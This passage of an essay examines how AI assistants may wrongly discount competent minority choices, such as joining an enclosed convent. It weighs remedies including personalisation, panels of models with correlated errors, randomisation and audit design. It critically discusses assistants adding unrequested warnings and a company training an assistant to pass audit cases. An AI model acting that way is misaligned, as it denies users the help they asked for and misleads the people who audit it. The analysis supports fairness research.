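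But some of the 150 will also say no, perhaps because a brother is reading the screen. An assistant that always accepts the answer will fail them, while one that never accepts it will treat hundreds of competent women as victims. Okin would emphasise the first danger and Khader the second. The right balance probably depends on how common coercion is and how much harm persistent questions do.

### What a company owes its users

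In his review of Rawls's later book, *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel writes that libertarian and egalitarian liberals agree that government should be neutral between conceptions of the good life. A state has special reasons to be neutral, because it can imprison people and they can't easily opt out of its laws. An AI company can't imprison anyone, and its customers can switch to a competitor. Few people think a Catholic publisher wrongs atheists by declining to print their books. An AI company may similarly want its assistant to stand for something, and any usable assistant needs some view of what is reasonable.

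This objection succeeds against a general duty of neutrality, but the four premises don't depend on one. A printer who uses cheaper paper for a church's leaflets than for other customers' without saying so cheats the church, however small his shop is. If a company offers its assistant as help for everybody, it owes the auditor either a letter as good as a business school applicant would get or a plain statement that she won't get one. A company that openly sold a career coach for ambitious secular professionals would owe her much less, since she would know to go elsewhere.

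Switching to another assistant helps only if that assistant judges differently. If every widely used assistant discounted the same choices, their users would be a little more like citizens, who must live with whatever standard their state adopts. The companies would still have no police to enforce their standard, but the reply that customers can leave would be much weaker. It is unclear how much each company would then owe the people whom all of them serve badly, especially if none of them had chosen to be alike.

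## Ways to reduce the correlation and their costs

A company's obligations to the people its assistant serves badly depend partly on its alternatives and their drawbacks. A remedy can change how often or how severely the assistant wrongly discounts competent choices. It can also spread these errors more widely among users, so that one community no longer bears most of them, or change how the errors affect what people go on to do.

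A remedy must also account for people who are being coerced. Suppose a woman called Clara sends an assistant the same request as the auditor, word for word, because the prioress has told her that her family will suffer unless she joins. An assistant that learns to respect the auditor's decision could easily end up helping the prioress coerce Clara.

### The user's own stated values

An assistant can set aside its own value standard and ask whether a choice fits what the user says she cares about. If the auditor writes that she wants a life of prayer, resigning fits, and the assistant writes the letter. This mainly reduces the size of the error. (Pourdavood's finding that naming a country barely changed Claude's advice doesn't count against the remedy, because a country is not a stated value.)

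This approach is weakest where the assistant has to interpret the person's values. Suppose the auditor writes that she wants to serve others. The assistant may conclude that a Catholic charity would serve more people than an enclosed convent, and recommend the charity as the choice that fits her values. It would then be relying on its own idea of service, and it would probably do the same with the next woman. It would do better to treat her decision as evidence of what she means, since a woman who wants to serve others and chooses enclosure presumably thinks that prayer is a service.

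That rule can't be absolute, or no choice could ever conflict with anyone's values. If the auditor also says that she will keep paying her mother's rent, and nuns in this convent have no income, the assistant should point out the conflict. It can do this without relying on its own opinion of convents, because the conflict is between two things she has said and a fact.

Clara will state whatever values the prioress wants her to. An assistant that judges her choice by her stated values therefore fails her unless it also checks, as the procedural benchmark requires, that nobody is forcing the choice.

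### Psychiatry's cultural exception

Psychiatrists have to recognise delusions without diagnosing whole religions. *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* quotes the definition of a delusion from the glossary of the DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual. Under that definition, a false belief is not a delusion if other members of the person's "culture or subculture" ordinarily accept it, as with an article of faith. A false belief that involves a value judgment is a delusion only if the judgment is "so extreme as to defy credibility".

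The main text of the current edition, the DSM-5-TR of 2022, instead defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", as quoted in *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Buddhist meditators. The manual mentions culture when it describes bizarre delusions, which are implausible and "not understandable to same-culture peers". Taken literally, that phrase helps to separate bizarre delusions from ordinary ones but exempts nobody. A company looking for a model should therefore use the explicit exception from 2013.

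One possible rule is that an assistant must not discount a choice because of the values behind it if members of some community ordinarily accept those values. The rule clearly covers the auditor, since Catholics have accepted enclosed convents for centuries. It reduces the size of the error and is fairly easy to apply, because the assistant needs to know only whether a community accepts a value, not whether the community is right.

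It does less for people whose unusual commitments no community shares. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* distinguishes between beliefs whose content comes from the culture and beliefs that thousands of peers share. A woman who has read about the desert monks and wants to live as a hermit, under rules she wrote herself, has a cultural source for her commitment but no peers who share it. She may have chosen as carefully as the auditor did. *Cultural Invariance and the Diagnosis of Delusions* (2001) proposes looking at how a person processes information, regardless of what their culture accepts. An assistant could likewise look at how the woman reached her decision, which again leads to the procedural benchmark.

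The exception can also protect too much. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review, discusses beliefs that resemble delusions but that the diagnostic manuals may miss. *Schizophrenia*, an interview study with Baloch families, shows the consequences a mistake can have. A man with the illness came home and told his wife that her brothers had sent someone to kill him. Her family took the accusation seriously enough to propose negotiations with his. If a would-be nun says that the prioress sends her messages through the radio, an assistant shouldn't be less concerned because the request is religious, since other would-be nuns would find the claim about the radio as strange as anyone else would.

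Psychiatrists can also record a religious or spiritual problem without diagnosing a disorder. *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues, 2025) describes an expansion of that category to include moral problems. An assistant could likewise help an auditor with doubts about her vocation without taking them as a sign that she can't decide.

The exception is irrelevant to Clara's case, because an assistant can't tell from Catholics' acceptance of convents whether anyone threatened her. The rule should cover a community's values but never its methods of pressure, even if its members consider those methods normal.

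### Personalisation

A personalised assistant adapts to one user, based on what she tells it or what it infers about her. One that remembered the auditor's four visits to the convent would have no reason to ask whether she was rushing. If it learned well, the error would be smaller. The error would also be less widely shared, because the assistant would apply a somewhat different standard to each user.

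*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists respect for different values among the benefits of personalisation, and profiling and the reinforcement of biases among the risks. Profiling is more likely when a model infers a user's traits, and the reinforcement of biases can be stronger when users rate its replies. The financial emails that brought in an adviser's faith show how a label can affect writing on an unrelated subject. An assistant that labels the auditor a "devout Catholic" might start adding prayers to letters about her student loan. The error would still be shared across users, but it would now come from treating Catholics as a type.

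Flattery is the opposite danger, because a model that learns from the auditor's approval may echo her mood. Kirk and colleagues also point out that minorities may have to do more work to adapt a system whose defaults don't suit them. For example, the auditor might have to correct three letters before the assistant adjusts, while a would-be sailor gets a good one at once.

Personalisation may not preserve variety either. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated 100 researchers who could search for good solutions to a problem by learning from colleagues, exploring alone or asking an AI system. In the version where the AI partly replaced learning from colleagues, a community with personalised AI did best in the long run if its members asked it fairly rarely. When they asked much more often, they all settled on a mediocre solution,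 and a community in which only half had the AI did better. The simulation is only a loose guide, because ways of life have no single scale of success, but it suggests that people who get tailored answers can still converge.

Memory could help Clara if the assistant recalls that she was planning a wedding two months ago. But if the prioress has dictated her messages from the start, the stored profile makes a forced wish look settled. Anyone who holds her phone may also be able to read what she once said in confidence.

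### Questions instead of verdicts

If the assistant asks the auditor what draws her to this convent, it gives her no verdict to absorb. A thousand women will answer that question differently, and their decisions will depend more on their own reasons. This remedy mainly reduces the effect of the error, although it also makes the outcomes less alike.

The assistant still chooses the question. "Have you thought about how hard it will be to return to accountancy?" is a verdict with a question mark, and if every would-be nun gets it, the error is as widely shared as before. A fair question is one that the assistant would also put to someone leaving for a polar station. It should also accept the answer and not hold back the work in the meantime. It could write the resignation letter first and put one question underneath. (Someone who has asked "Do you think I should go?" wants an opinion, and a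 string of questions would only frustrate her.)

Asking privately about pressure is the remedy most likely to reach Clara, because it gives her a chance to mention the threat. But if the prioress is reading over her shoulder, Clara will say that all is well. When anyone asks for help with a commitment that is hard to reverse, the assistant could therefore explain how to withdraw later and where to get confidential help. Clara would get this information without having to admit anything, and it wouldn't single out nuns, because would-be sailors would get it too.

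### What Condorcet's theorem requires

Another obvious remedy is for the auditor to ask a second assistant. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and they err independently, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty.

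With $p = 0.7$ and three voters, the majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If voters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time with five voters and more than 99.99% of the time with 101, because most of them are unlikely to be wrong at once. If they all copy the same source, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 70% of the time however many vote.

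Competence matters as much as independence. In an earlier example, three services each discounted 65% of a minority's competent choices. If they erred independently, a majority of the three would discount such a choice 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 similar services would do so about 99.9% of the time. When most voters are wrong about nuns, adding more independent voters makes the verdict worse. A varied set of assistants can still help the auditor, because she needs only one adviser who will help her properly. The chance that at least one of the three will do so is about 73%, compared with 35% for a single service.

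In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of a correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Whether the auditor should enter the convent may have no single correct answer, so the theorem better fits the question of whether her decision is informed and uncoerced, which does have one, at least roughly. In a working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) also argue that independence and competence pull against each other. This is easy to imagine with AI models, which may become more accurate but less independent by learning from the same sources.

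A panel can disagree and still work well. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often a user would see at least two advisers on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but the user sees such a split in about 61% of cases. If each adviser's accuracy is below 80%, such a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At 70% accuracy, that happens with 14 advisers.

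An auditor who gets mixed answers therefore needn't conclude that the assistants are useless. Unanimous answers deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because assistants that share errors can all be wrong together. Sasahara and colleagues' results come from a model, not from tests of real assistants.

### Whether a second assistant is really a second opinion

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A user who switches from one leading assistant to another may therefore gain less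 independence than a user who switches to a less accurate one.

A standard formula turns such correlations into a number of opinions. If $k$ advisers have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance formula used earlier for the share of discounted choices. However many advisers someone adds, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$.

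Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the models were worth 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for the human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they agreed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts on product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so another company's model added more than another prompt did. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), even two models that differed only in the random seed for their training made partly different errors, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24.

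| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models judging pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations labelling products | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 10 models judging which reply is better | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 3 assistants forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last row comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, in which Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. (Spiro puts the three at about 1.3 effective forecasters, but the formula gives 1.18.) The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the assistants have in common, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three faced the same outcome. If two people forecast events that happen half the time, and each guesses at random around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their guesses are unrelated,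 but their errors, measured this way, correlate at 0.86.

Spiro also looked for signs that assistants had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT launched, people's forecasts did not move detectably towards the models' once Spiro allowed for movement towards the truth. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. Across five topics, the models' errors also resembled errors people had made before ChatGPT existed. If that holds for views about convents, the auditor's human advisers may share the models' errors.

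None of these panels advised anybody on how to live, and several of the models are no longer current. If the auditor's three assistants had an error correlation of 0.36, they would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Her actual figure could be higher or lower, since Israelsen and colleagues found that models agreed about Jehovah's Witnesses but not about Buddhists.

Asking another assistant changes the effect of the error only if the auditor has noticed the error. She should choose an assistant from another company and ask it to write the letter, so that she can compare the assistants' work as well as their opinions. Clara might also benefit if the second assistant asks about pressure when the first did not. But the prioress can also keep switching assistants until she finds one that doesn't ask.

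### Presenting a dissenting view

People don't always use several opinions well. In experiments reported in *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict facts such as a stranger's income, with advice from one, three or five AI systems. In two of the three tasks, people answered more accurately with three advisers than with one, and five brought no further gain.

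Unanimous advice made people abandon correct answers. In the income task with three advisers, participants who were right when the panel was wrong kept their answer 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60% if one adviser dissented. The same happened in the other two tasks. But when five advisers split three to two, the advice didn't improve accuracy, apparently because the near-even split confused people. The advisers were simple decision trees, with explanations written by GPT-4o, and the researchers had selected the trees to differ, so chatbots would probably differ less.

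A single assistant could provide some of this benefit by presenting a view that its own standard doesn't favour. If the auditor's mother asks how to stop her daughter from joining a convent, the assistant could explain why some women flourish in convents and why others leave. Zhang and colleagues' models could write more varied replies when asked for them. This remedy doesn't correct the error in the assistant's standard, but it weakens the error's effect.

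The auditor asked for a letter, and a debate about convents would be another thing she didn't request. If the assistant has added a paragraph on burnout, deleting it is better than adding a second one on contented nuns. A dissenting view belongs only where the assistant is already giving an opinion. If Clara asks whether a prioress may threaten a family, the assistant should say no, without offering the other side.

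### Deliberate randomisation

A company could train several value standards and assign them at random. Suppose it has five, and under each one the assistant always discounts the choices of a different fifth of fifty equal-sized communities. Every community, including the convent, is then discounted under one standard out of five. The chance that the assistant discounts a would-be nun's choice is still 20%, so randomisation changes who is affected by the error without reducing its size.

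The effect depends on how often the company draws the standard. If it draws once per user, 20% of the women face the hostile standard every time. The errors are no longer concentrated in particular communities, but the homogenization ratio for individuals stays as high as before. If the company draws again for each conversation, a woman's three requests are like the three independent services in the earlier example. Only 0.8% of women then have their choice discounted every time, and the auditor could get a different standard by asking again in a new conversation.

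Making an assistant's wording more random is no substitute. Pourdavood had set the randomness to its maximum and still got identical survey answers on most questions. Choosing among existing models at random may not be enough either. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers ranking people purely by chance, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. (Some of those applicants may have suited the job badly, so not all of that gap is error.)

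The moral objection to randomisation is that the company would knowingly leave to chance how well it treats people. If it knows which standard discounts nuns, it should fix that standard instead of applying it to a fifth of them. Randomisation makes sense only as insurance against errors the company hasn't found. It is also risky for Clara, because if only some of the standards lead the assistant to ask about pressure, the prioress can resend the request until the assistant doesn't ask.

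### Assistants run by communities

A diocese could run its own assistant, set up with information about what a prioress looks for in an application. This would reduce the error for the auditor and make errors across society less uniform, but members of the diocese would share whatever errors the new assistant makes. If the diocese builds it by writing instructions for an existing model, some of that model's errors may remain too.

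*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) offers a general argument for having many systems. It draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who uses the term "bottleneck" for a narrow place people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. Fishkin wants several sources of authority over what is worth pursuing. A general assistant affects many people but has little control over their choices, since nobody needs its approval to enter a convent. A community's assistant affects fewer people, but it could control them more strictly if leaders read the conversations or expect members to use nothing else.

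It could also entrench the leaders' views, a new form of the problem of minorities within minorities. Suppose that 820 of 1,000 young adults in a community want to stay and 180 want to leave, and that all have chosen competently.

| Assistant | Would-be stayers discounted | Would-be leavers discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 30% (246) | 5% (9) | 255 |
| Run by community leaders | 5% (41) | 60% (108) | 149 |

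The community's assistant makes far fewer errors overall, but it discounts the choices of twelve times as many people who want to leave. Those people need private access to another assistant. Ordinary members and people who have left could also help write the community's standard, although leaders who want control may not invite them.

If the convent runs the assistant, this remedy is the most dangerous one for Clara, because she would be reporting the prioress's threat to the prioress. Kirk and colleagues say that assistants for small communities share many of the risks of personalised ones. Loss of privacy would be among the worst of those risks in this case.

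### How to audit an assistant

All these remedies need testing. An audit can show a company where the error is and whether a remedy has reduced it, though an audit doesn't change any of the three things by itself.

The auditor's case can serve as a template. A simulated user asks for a resignation letter because she is leaving an audit firm to enter an enclosed convent, where she has stayed four times over two years. In a second version, she is leaving to join a remote research station for good. Everything else stays the same, including her age, her tone, the income she gives up and how hard it would be to return. Other cases should cover plans, applications and tasks in which the assistant acts as an agent, because some forms of discounting never appear in a conversation.

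Before anyone sees a reply, assessors should read each case with the destination blanked out and confirm that the choice meets the procedural benchmark for competence. Since they don't know whether the person is going to a convent or to the Antarctic, their opinion of nuns can't affect their assessment.

Raters then decide whether and how each reply discounts the choice. Some raters should come from the group, since a former novice will notice that a grammatical application is flat when an outsider would miss it. Outsiders are also useful, because insiders may take an ordinary pension warning as an insult. The insiders should include both ordinary members and people who have left. The audit should report insiders' and outsiders' ratings separately, since an average would hide any disagreement between them. AI raters would be cheaper, but Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges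 tend to overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because the judges make the same mistakes.

The audit also needs cases like Clara's, with signs of pressure in both the religious and the secular versions. An assistant that never questions anyone would have a discount rate of zero for competent choices but would fail every coerced user, so a useful report gives both the discount rate and how often the assistant fails coerced users.

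The number of cases depends on the difference that the audit should detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two discount rates and $\bar{p}$ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

cases. For rates of 10% and 5%, this gives 435. The invented rates of 30% for would-be nuns and 8% for their secular counterparts would need only 49 per group, while 6% against 5% would need about 8,200. The formula treats the groups as independent, so an analysis that uses the matching of cases may need fewer.

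The 435 cases have to be distinct. If a tester writes 44 prompts and runs each ten times, the test produces 440 replies. But if replies to the same prompt correlate at 0.9, ten of them provide about as much information as 1.1 independent replies, and the whole set provides as much as about 48. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* makes the same point about panels of judges, where treating every vote as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Combining 29 personal situations with 15 tasks would also produce 435 prompts, but replies about the same situation may resemble each other, so a careful tester would write more situations.

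An audit of fifty ways of life at the 5% significance level would raise two or three false alarms on average even if the assistant treated everyone alike. Testers should therefore check each apparent problem with fresh cases. They should also keep the cases private, so that a company can't train its assistant to pass them, and repeat the audit whenever the company replaces the model.
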